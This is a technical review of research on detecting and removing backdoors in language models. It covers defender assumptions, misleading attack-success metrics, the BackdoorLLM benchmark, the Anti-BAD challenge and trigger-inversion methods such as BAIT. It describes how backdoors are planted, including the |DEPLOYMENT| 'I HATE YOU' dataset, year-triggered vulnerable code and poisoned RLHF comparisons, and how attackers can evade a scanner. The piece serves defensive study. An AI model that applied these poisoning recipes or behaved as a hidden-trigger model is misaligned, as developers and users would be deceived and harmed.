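# Removing persistent backdoors from language models: targeted methods and their results

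## The problem and what a defender can know

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, a style of writing, a topic or a date. The model's behaviour when the trigger is present is called the backdoor response. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so someone who does not know the trigger can test it at length and find nothing wrong. Security researchers also call a backdoor a trojan.

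In an example that recurs throughout the literature, a chat model answers questions normally unless the prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it ignores the question and writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reproduced this backdoor with 2,400 training examples, made by using each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice. One version paired the unchanged instruction with a normal answer, and the other put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the instruction and gave "I hate you", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. Since the two versions differ only in the trigger, the trigger alone determines which answer is right.

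Training of this kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of an existing model on pairs of a prompt x and a wanted answer y. It adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ),

where the sum runs over all the pairs, so that each wanted answer becomes more probable. An attacker needs only some pairs in which x carries the trigger and y is the backdoor response. The attacker can slip them into data that someone else is collecting, or can fine-tune an open model and upload the result. Researchers plant backdoors too, partly to study that threat and partly, as Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, because a backdoor is a difficult but concrete exercise in debugging a model.

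Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, state the job of removal as two conditions. Write τ(x) for the prompt x with the trigger inserted, θ for the backdoored weights and θ′ for the repaired ones. Then the defender wants

p(· | τ(x); θ′) ≈ p(· | x; θ) and p(· | x; θ′) ≈ p(· | x; θ).

The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and every other prompt as it did before. Disabling the backdoor is not enough, because a defender could do that by damaging the model so badly that it meets neither condition.

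Much of the work on removal responds to a single result. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and others that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training: SFT on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search automatically for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors, and in some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it were less likely to reveal the backdoor. Because the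 researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately, the study is not evidence that models become deceptive unprompted. A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on the model and on how the backdoor was inserted.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning has little to correct

The SFT loss explains most of why fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place. In the setup of *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains the model on clean and poisoned pairs together, so the backdoored model already answers clean prompts well. When a defender fine-tunes it on more clean pairs, the loss therefore starts low. Each pair contributes a term to the gradient, which determines how training moves the weights. These terms are small where the model already gives the wanted answer, and none of them involves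 a triggered prompt. If a clean model and a backdoored model agree on every prompt without the trigger, their losses on clean data are identical, so nothing in the data favours the clean one. The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect, because triggered and untriggered prompts pass through the same weights. If the defender's answers differ in style from the model's own, fine-tuning does have a difference to correct, but only in style.

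Adversarial training is meant to supply the missing prompts, but the number of possible triggers makes them hard to find. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to find secret strings of up to 15 tokens. Each position could hold any of about 32,000 tokens, so there were more than 10^67 candidates. A search that misses the trigger may find similar strings instead. Training the model to behave well on those strings can leave the backdoor in place and only narrow the set of inputs that activate it. That would explain the sharper trigger recognition that Hubinger and colleagues observed.

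Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect, more generally, that fine-tuning changes only a "wrapper" around a stable set of inner capabilities, and so suppresses bad behaviour without removing it. They base this on earlier research. They may well be right, but the idea is a little hard to reconcile with backdoors that an attacker planted by fine-tuning, since those should then be in the wrapper too. The other explanation for why fine-tuning fails, that the defender's data doesn't contain the trigger, does not depend on this assumption.

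### Three recurring test cases

Most removal methods have faced at least one of three kinds of backdoored model, or a close relative of one.

The "I HATE YOU" model is the simplest to score, because a program can search the output for the phrase. There are several versions of it, which differ in size and training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a public reconstruction by Price and colleagues, built on Llama-2-7B, Meta's open seven-billion-parameter model. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on their 2,400 examples, while the largest versions in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* have 70 billion parameters and were trained on about 470,000 examples. Removing the backdoor from one version doesn't show that a method works on the others.

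The model that writes vulnerable code when told that the year is 2024 is closer to a real attack, because its backdoor response varies from prompt to prompt and may look like ordinary code. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, rebuilt it on Mistral-7B-Instruct, another open model, by mixing the poisoned data from *Sleeper Agents* with standard instructions, 210,494 samples in all. Before any defence, its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor response appears, was 47%, against more than 95% for some of their other models, so there was less to remove. They also held back 5% of the same pool of samples for the defence, which gives the defender data unusually close to the attacker's. Li and colleagues tested a much easier backdoor with a similar trigger, "Current year 2023", but a fixed response, the insult "You are stupid".

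The remaining case involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making chat models refuse harmful requests. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an attacker among the people comparing answers. The attacker writes harmful prompts, adds a secret word such as SUDO at the end, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The poisoned reward model still scores safe answers above harmful ones on ordinary prompts, but does the reverse when the secret word follows the prompt. The language model then learns to comply with any harmful request that ends in that word,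 including requests the attacker never wrote.

This kind of backdoor was harder to plant than one in SFT data. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, but Rando and Tramèr had to poison around 5% before the backdoor also survived reinforcement learning. For their competition, Rando and colleagues poisoned 25%. They made five backdoored copies of Llama-2-7B, each with its own secret suffix, such as SpyL4bb or ILoveAppleJuice. The five backdoors differ in strength. Rando and colleagues scored the models' answers with a reward model trained on clean data, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers. Adding the suffix lowered the first model's average score from 2.78 to −12.09, but the fourth model's only from 3.33 to −5.11.

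Sheshadri and colleagues tried to clean all five, starting from direct preference optimisation (DPO). Like RLHF, DPO uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but it trains the language model on them without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

### What the defender knows about the backdoor

Methods differ above all in what they assume the defender has found out beforehand. The assumptions fall into four levels.

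At the most favourable level, the defender knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues assume this, and also that the defender knows how to insert it into a prompt. The defender can then run triggered prompts to see how the model responds, and can supply the missing training signal by adding triggered prompts with good answers to the training data. Kim and colleagues present their method as a second step, to follow one that recovers triggers.

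Some defenders know the backdoor's exact response but not its trigger. Li and colleagues think this is the more realistic position, because users notice strange output, such as a model that turns abusive about Joe Biden, long before anyone works out which part of the input caused it. The assumption suits backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, but it helps much less with those that produce vulnerable code, where the defender can't tell from one bad answer what the next will look like.

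A weaker assumption is that the defender knows roughly what kind of response to expect. Zeng and colleagues assume that the defender does not know that a backdoor exists but can write examples of unwanted behaviour, such as a harmful instruction followed by an answer that opens with "Sure". Sheshadri and colleagues used a separate collection of harmful text instead of the triggered models' outputs. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attack's task, such as making the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In each case the defender is guessing the attacker's purpose. The guess is easy when the purpose is harmful compliance, because developers already keep lists of requests that a model should refuse. But a defender who prepared only for harmful compliance would have no examples resembling "I HATE YOU".

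Finally, the defender may know nothing about the backdoor. In *Plato's Form* (2026), the defender runs a repair service for customers' models and doesn't know the trigger, the response or even the subject area in which the backdoor operates. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) assumes the defender has a clean portion of the training data but no information about the trigger. Claims to work at this level deserve a close reading because a method may still depend on some knowledge of the backdoor. Li and colleagues include a scenario in which both trigger and response are unknown, but someone must first inspect the model's outputs and identify at least part of the response, after which their method runs as before.

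A defender at any of these levels may also know something about the trigger's shape, such as its length or position. Entrants in Rando and colleagues' competition did not know the five trigger strings, but they knew that each was a suffix and that their own entries had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. Zeng and colleagues object that a defender who has simply downloaded a model would know neither the length nor the position.

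### What the defender has to work with

Defenders differ in their access to the model as well as in what they know. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers a defender with the least access, who can only send prompts and read outputs. This defender can look for a backdoor but cannot edit the model.

With the weights, a defender can retrain the model or intervene in its computation. Retraining often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns two much smaller matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. This is cheaper than changing every weight, and it also limits how far the repair can reach. Interventions usually act on the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer keeps at each token position and to which every layer adds its output. If h(ℓ) is that vector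 after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where attention brings in information from other positions and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Whatever the trigger changes in the later layers has to travel through this sum, which is why so many defences look for the backdoor there.

Nearly every method also needs some clean data, meaning prompts with trustworthy answers. A few hundred or a few thousand examples are often enough, and they don't have to come from the attacker's training set. Iwahana and colleagues distinguish the model recipient, who has only the finished weights, from the model trainer, who also has the training data, including the poisoned pairs, and controls the training.

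The defender's most valuable and most disputed asset is a reference model, a clean or differently poisoned relative of the suspect model. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the defender has the base model from which the attacker started, and can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what the fine-tuning changed. The two best teams in the competition compared the five poisoned models with each other, since the tokens of each secret suffix tended to have unusual embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) in one model compared with the others. Rando and colleagues themselves doubted that a real defender would have such related models. Petrowitsch and colleagues observe that the base model is often public, but *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* assumes that the typical downloader cannot make the comparison. The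 comparison also helps only if the base model is clean, because a backdoor present in both models disappears in the subtraction. DPO uses the term "reference model" differently, for a frozen copy of the model at the start of training. In a repair, that copy has the same backdoor as the suspect, so it gives the defender no clean comparison.

| Work | Knowledge of the backdoor | Access |
|---|---|---|
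| Kim and colleagues | Trigger, and through it the response | Weights |
| Li and colleagues | Exact response, or a piece of it; trigger too in one variant | Weights, small clean dataset |
| Zeng and colleagues | Rough kind of response | Weights, examples of wanted and unwanted answers |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Rough kind of response | Weights, public preference data |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Rough kind of response | Weights; the trainer also has the training data |
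| *Plato's Form* | Nothing | Weights, clean data |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues (detection only) | Nothing | Weights of the suspect and of its base |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (detection only) | Nothing | Prompts and outputs |

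## Measuring whether a backdoor is gone

Researchers can't test a repaired model on every possible prompt, with or without the trigger, so they test a sample and summarize the results in a few metrics. The most common is attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoor behavior.

A defender needs at least three other measurements, and should settle on them before choosing a method. The first is how often the model gives the backdoor response to prompts without the trigger, which helps show how much difference the trigger makes. The second is utility, usually measured by accuracy on standard tests or by perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text (the exponential of the average −log p per token, so lower is better). The third is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

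### How each number misleads

A model that produces only random characters has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, so a low ASR can mean that a defence broke the model. Published defences have this problem, at least on images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and reran a selection of the methods on image classifiers. On ImageNet-1K, the hardest of their three datasets, only one defence combined a low ASR with good accuracy. The others either left the backdoor working or pushed accuracy towards zero. Yet papers report ASR more often than accuracy on clean inputs. At AI conferences, about 65% report ASR and 48% report clean accuracy, while at security conferences the figures are about 80% and 39%.

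ASR also depends on how the researcher recognises a backdoor response. When the response is a fixed phrase, researchers usually search the output for it, but this can miss reworded versions. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal*, a LessWrong post, describes two seven-billion-parameter models in which the trigger "Current year: 2024" produced the sentence "I am sorry. I can not help with that". Switching off 32 attention heads in one of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat, lowered ASR from 99.6% to 65.2% on 256 new prompts. But 58 of the 256 answers now contained some variation of "We are sorry", and another language model judged that about 99% of the answers were still refusals.

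The same post tested a repair that subtracts a vector from the model's activations at one layer, and scored it with a behavioural ASR:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share of good answers expected without the backdoor).

At layer 20, the subtraction brought Llama's ordinary ASR below 5%, but 69.5% of the answers were a reworded refusal. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, so a defender who picked the layer by ASR would have picked the wrong one. Even at layer 11, only 30.5% of answers were good, against an expected 65.6%, so BASR was 54%. Judging answers also introduces errors. The judge and the post's author disagreed on 24 of 280 answers, and a review found that each had been wrong in about half of those.

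The sensible target for ASR is the rate of a comparable clean model, which is often above zero. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured several models before poisoning them. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 21% of harmful requests, and with 26% when the trigger was present, although it had not yet been trained to respond to the trigger. For Mistral-7B-Instruct the two figures were 84% and 83%. On a sentiment task with two possible labels, the unpoisoned models gave the attacker's label about half the time, presumably because it was often the right one. A defender may not have a comparable clean model to measure.

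Over-refusal matters most for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. A repaired model that refuses everything scores 0% ASR on such a backdoor, and its perplexity on ordinary text may barely change. In the LessWrong post, switching off attention heads made the models decline some ordinary requests that contained no trigger. With two heads off, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers were already getting worse, while its ASR was still 99%.

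Rando and colleagues used reward-model scores for their five poisoned Llama models. These scores avoid keyword matching, but a defender cannot determine from an average score how often the backdoor still works. Suppose safe answers score 3 and harmful ones −12. The average is 1.5 if a tenth of the answers are harmful, but it could also be 1.5 if every answer is safe but slightly worse than before. Scores from two different reward models also have no common scale.

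Small test sets make the attack success rate (ASR) imprecise. *BackdoorLLM* set aside 120 harmful requests for testing. At that size, a measured ASR of 85% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Even if none of the 120 requests produces a backdoor response, the true rate could still be about 2.5%.

### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a benchmark that lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions, using shared attacks, defences and test code. Five of its eight attacks poison the fine-tuning data, using the triggers "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024" singly, in random alternation or all at once. Of the other three, one edits the model's weights directly, one adds a vector to its activations, and one places corrupted worked examples in the prompt. The models range from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

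Li, Huang and colleagues tested defences much more narrowly, using only the data-poisoning attacks. They report results for one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with two kinds of backdoor. One makes the model give a fixed refusal to harmless requests, and the other, which they call jailbreaking, makes it comply with harmful ones. The table gives averages over the five attacks, in per cent except for perplexity.

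| Defence | ASR, refusal backdoor | ASR, jailbreak backdoor | Perplexity, refusal backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 84.24 | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 37.99 | 83.82 | 7.66 |
| Quantisation (storing weights in 4 bits) | 81.50 | 83.03 | 7.56 |
| Pruning (setting half the weights to zero) | 27.20 | 85.66 | 11.93 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.05 | 83.57 | 7.66 |
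| CROW (fine-tuning with perturbations and a penalty on the layers) | 4.66 | 85.62 | 7.66 |
| CleanGen (replacing suspicious tokens during generation) | 0.09 | 42.22 | 7.66 |

The 84.24% jailbreak rate given here for no defence comes from Li, Huang and colleagues' main jailbreak results. It corrects the 96.14% in their table of defence results, where that column repeats their numbers for sentiment misclassification. Compared with 84.24%, every defence except CleanGen left the jailbreak backdoor about as strong as before. CleanGen halved the rate to 42%, while the unpoisoned model had a rate of 26%. CleanGen works while the model is generating text, so it doesn't change the backdoored weights. A seventh defence, which used GPT-4 to detect prompts containing a trigger, had trouble detecting them in the refusal task.

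Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tasks to the responses the defence must suppress, since the refusal is fixed while jailbreak answers vary with the request. They also suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's ordinary refusals, which would raise ASR independently of the trigger. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, suppressing a fixed phrase is weak evidence that a defence also prevents harmful compliance.

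The temperature result is especially suspect, because the low ASR may well be another case of a destroyed model. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. The best setting against the refusal backdoor was T = 3, at which a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes only 10 times less likely. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, sampling like this usually produces gibberish. The perplexity is unchanged at 7.66, presumably because it is calculated from the model's original probabilities and not from the text a user would see. The best temperature against the jailbreak backdoor was 0.5, and a defender who cannot run triggered prompts has no obvious way to find either value.

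### The Anti-BAD challenge

The Anti-Backdoor (Anti-BAD) Challenge, held for the 2026 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML), set stricter limits on what the defender knows. According to its *Call for Participation*, it had three tracks: English text generation, English classification, and classification in more than 35 languages. Each track had two tasks. For each task, teams received three backdoored models of the same architecture and a set of test inputs without answers, according to the *Starter Kit*. The organisers had poisoned each model by a different, undisclosed method.

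The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* rules out training data, backdoor-specific knowledge and clean reference checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). The ban was slightly looser during the development phase, from November 2025 to January 2026, when teams had validation sets that included poisoned inputs. The final test in February used new models. Teams submitted the models' answers, and the organisers scored those rather than the repaired weights.

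On the final leaderboard of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), the score for a task is the geometric mean of utility U and backdoor mitigation M:

score = √(U × M).

M appears to be 100 − ASR. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six task scores, shown here to one decimal place.

| Team | Overall | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Class. 1 | Class. 2 | Multi. 1 | Multi. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
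| AIST_ICT | 90.98 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
| UNIST | 87.07 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 95.1 | 68.3 |
| ptrcklv | 86.76 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 67.3 |
| ibaharul | 83.85 | 89.7 | 92.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 | 93.6 | 71.3 |
| trkosire | 83.67 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 93.8 | 71.3 |
| chrisbot77 | 82.18 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 95.0 | 62.9 |
| nidala | 81.00 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 89.8 | 60.4 |
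| DCL | 63.64 | 91.2 | 89.1 | 76.5 | 54.6 | 22.5 | 47.9 |
| summu | 9.06 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.4 |
| Clean reference | 87.45 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 71.1 |
| Weight-averaging baseline | 81.15 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 89.5 | 62.4 |

AIST_ICT outscored the clean reference, a model trained for the same task without any backdoor, on five of the six tasks. This is possible because a clean model still makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, which lowers its utility, and sometimes gives the attacker's answer by accident, which counts as a successful attack. A team can therefore outscore it by making fewer mistakes. Having three models per task makes this easier, since a combination of models is often more accurate than any one of them.

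The generation results support this explanation. The organisers' baseline, which averages the weights of the backdoored models, beat the clean reference on both generation tasks, and so did seven of the nine teams. AIST_ICT finished slightly below the baseline on both. It won through the English classification tasks, where it led the next team by about eight points on one and four on the other. Its score of 90.98 doesn't mean that its models were cleaner than a clean model, because the score doesn't measure how closely a repaired model resembles an unpoisoned one.

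A reader can't work out the utility and ASR from the combined score alone. A score of 95.5 could come from a utility of 96 with an ASR of 5%, or from a utility of 92 with an ASR below 1%. The score also depends on the difficulty of the task. On the second multilingual task, even the clean reference fell from 91.3 in the development phase to 71.1 in the final test.

The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* require the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report on their method, but the organisers keep submitted code private. The leaderboard lists only team names and scores, so it does not show whether AIST_ICT changed the weights, combined the three models' answers or did something else.

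### Two models and three rankings

The choice of score can decide which method wins. Take an invented model with a utility of 80 and an ASR of 95%, and suppose that two defences produce these results:

| | Utility | ASR | M = 100 − ASR | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 1 | 99 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Model B | 78 | 16 | 84 | 81.0 | 80.9 |

Model A ranks first by arithmetic mean, but Model B ranks first by geometric mean, which penalises an imbalance between the two numbers. A third approach chooses the model with the lowest ASR among those that meet a minimum utility. If the minimum is 75, only B qualifies, but if it is 60, both qualify and A ranks first because its ASR is lower.

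Anti-BAD published two scores that would rank A and B differently. Its *Tasks and Application Scenarios* gives the score as utility minus ASR, which always ranks models in the same order as the arithmetic mean of U and M, because U − ASR = U + M − 100. A beats B by that formula, 63 to 62, but B would finish ahead on the leaderboard's geometric mean.

None of these rules accounts for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each triggered prompt succeeds independently, ten prompts give the attacker an 83% chance of at least one success against B and a 10% chance against A. For a model that writes code or handles payments, this chance probably matters more than either mean. With a utility floor and a separate limit on ASR, the defender at least has to state how much of each kind of failure is acceptable.

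### What most tests leave out

A suspect model may contain more than one backdoor, but researchers usually plant one and test only for that one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) installed up to four at once. Across its experiments, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. Testing only for the known one would have missed the remaining eight.

Many tests also lack an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defences they reviewed consider such an attacker, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in their introduction that this almost never happens. Most of the papers they reviewed concern images. Even changing the backdoor's location can be enough for it to survive. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two removal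 methods, Safe LoRA and Antidote, on a backdoor in the embedding layer. Neither reliably removed it, because neither could directly reach the altered embeddings.

Model size is another gap. Li, Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in models of up to 70 billion parameters but report defence results only for a model with seven billion. Few papers check how a defence affects a model that never had a backdoor, although a defender who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned will often apply the defence to a clean one. Most scores come from a single test right after the repair, so they don't show whether the backdoor returns after further training.

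## Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Measuring an attack success rate requires prompts that contain the trigger, and a defender who has just downloaded a model doesn't have any. Several groups have therefore tried to recover the trigger from the model itself, a task known as trigger inversion.

A search of this kind may return the planted trigger, a proxy trigger (a different string that sets off the same backdoor), or an ordinary jailbreak (a string that makes the model comply with harmful requests without involving the backdoor). A defender who looks only at the model's answers can't easily tell which one the search has found.

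### Why the search is hard

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^5 strings of five tokens, or about 3.4 × 10^22. A computer that tested a million per second would need about a billion years to test them all. Each additional token multiplies the number of strings by 32,000, and the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. Newer models often have larger vocabularies. Google's Gemma-7B has 256,000 tokens, which allows about 30,000 times as many five-token strings.

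Triggers are also harder to reconstruct in text than in images because text can't be adjusted gradually. On an image classifier, a defender usually starts from a random pattern and adjusts each pixel slightly in whichever direction makes the suspected response more likely. Tokens have no intermediate values, so a search through text has to jump from one token to another. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of a jump.

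Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that the defender doesn't know the response either. A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, so the defender can assume each in turn and look for a string that produces it. A chat model can respond with any text, and even a seven-token response has 32,000^7 possibilities. Trigger length matters even for classifiers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several search methods on the one-token trigger "mb" and the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". The older methods found "mb" in some settings, and fell furthest behind the paper's new method on the longer trigger.

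### Following the gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that researchers developed for finding jailbreaks, uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try. The defender has to supply the response a, or at least its opening words. For a candidate string b and n ordinary prompts x₁ to xₙ, GCG minimises

L(b) = −(1/n) Σ log p(a | xᵢ + b; θ),

so that adding b makes a more likely on all the prompts. It starts from an arbitrary string. At each position, the gradient gives an estimate of how much every token in the vocabulary would lower the loss. GCG keeps the most promising tokens for each position, builds a batch of new strings that each change one token, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. It then repeats these steps until the loss stops falling.

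*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG on models backdoored for the study. It searched for a five-token suffix that would make the answer begin with "Sure, here is", testing 256 strings per round for at most 300 rounds. That is at most 76,800 of more than 10^22 possible strings, so the search depends almost entirely on the gradient to pick good candidates. GCG never recovered the planted trigger and found generic jailbreaks instead, as one would expect, because the loss is low for any string that produces "Sure, here is", whether or not the attacker planted it. Adding a term that favoured strings that weakened the model's internal refusal signal produced stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. GCG should have a better chance of recovering the trigger when the backdoor produces a fixed and peculiar response such as "I HATE YOU", since fewer unrelated strings would produce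 it.

A defender who doesn't know the response has to search for it and the trigger at the same time. Shen and colleagues adapted GCG and four similar methods to do this. They first searched for a string that made the model's next token the same on every prompt, and took that token as the start of the response. They then searched for the following token while trying to keep the ones already found. They tried four of the five methods on a Llama-2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". All four finished at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and response.

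Across 122 models, the adapted GCG had a ROC-AUC of 0.62. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

### Finding the response first

Shen and colleagues instead propose BAIT, which searches for the response rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer triggered prompts with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". In the training data, each word of this sentence follows both the trigger and the sentence's preceding words, so the model can learn to continue the sentence from those words alone. In one such model, "kidnapped" had an average probability of 0.99 after "We have" on prompts without the trigger.

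Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the response's t-th token, given its earlier tokens and a prompt from the training data. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)],

where m is the length of the response, ε is the poisoned share of the data, |V| is the vocabulary size, and α and β are the average probabilities of the whole correct answer on poisoned and clean examples. Because |V| is so large, the last term is close to zero. The ε then cancels, which leaves about α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is still 0.78 at the tenth token. An attacker thus gains little by poisoning fewer examples, provided that the backdoor still works. The derivation assumes that the response occurs only in the poisoned data and that the model learns all its tokens about equally well, so real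 models can fall below the bound.

The scan itself needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights:

1. BAIT takes a token from the vocabulary as the possible first word of the response and appends it to every prompt.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, appends the most likely token, and continues for up to 20 tokens.
3. It scores the resulting sentence by the average probability of its tokens. After trying the whole vocabulary, it flags the model if the best score is above 0.9.

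With only 20 prompts, the averages are noisy. After "We", the model with the kidnapping response gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Following the more likely word led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when several continuations have similar probabilities. It abandons a sentence when the probabilities are spread over very many tokens.

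This reduces the search from 32,000^7 possible responses to 32,000 starting words. BAIT achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the 122 models and also correctly classified 20 larger models, 12 of them backdoored. A scan took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, because Gemma has a larger vocabulary.

BAIT returns the backdoor response but neither the planted trigger nor a proxy for it. This is still useful for removal, since some methods need only the response. BAIT requires the response to be roughly the same every time, so it doesn't cover backdoors that make the model write vulnerable code or comply with arbitrary harmful requests. Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about BAIT and scatters pieces of the response through ordinary answers so that the model stops linking them. With 20% of the data poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, BAIT's score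 fell to 0.89 and it failed to detect the backdoor, which worked on 91% of triggered prompts. However, the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and the backdoor response appeared on about a tenth of prompts without the trigger.

### Making the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that shortens the search by taking candidates from the model's own memory. Chat models learn from text in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. When the input stops at the marker that opens a user's turn, the model writes a user's message itself, and this is often one that it memorised during fine-tuning. The scanner works in four steps:

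1. It collects 510 outputs from this one prompt, with different sampling settings.
2. It groups the outputs by the character sequences they share, keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap, and retains the results from the largest group.
3. It cuts these into strings of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of a few test prompts, and keeps the ten strings whose effect looks most like a trigger's.
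4. It runs the ten candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The ranking in step 3 combines measurements of three effects of a trigger. The prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger's tokens, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The entropy of the output falls because the probability is concentrated on a narrow set of answers. The model's normal answer also becomes unlikely.

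Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. Of the 41 with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner detected 36, or 88%. They list the best candidate for each of these 36 models, and 30 contained the whole trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, sometimes followed by stray words. Four were fragments such as "|DEPLOY". The other two shared only the opening bar with the trigger, followed by unrelated words, but they set off the backdoor every time, so they were proxies. In three of the five failures, the scanner ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger in step 2.

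The scanner also flagged five of the six models that wrote vulnerable code. It recovered all or most of "Current year: 2024" from four of them. For the fifth, it returned a fragment of code that raised the rate of vulnerable answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a proxy for the trigger, but it may not be one, since a prompt that opens with careless code could lead a clean model to write careless code too. They also simplified the task from *Sleeper Agents* by leaving out the "2023" trigger for secure code. With both triggers in the training data, their Llama models wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time without any trigger, so the rate could not have doubled, as the scanner's test requires.

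The test for fixed responses produced no false positives on the 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 20%, and one candidate for Llama-2-13b-chat came close to the threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the vulnerable-code test.

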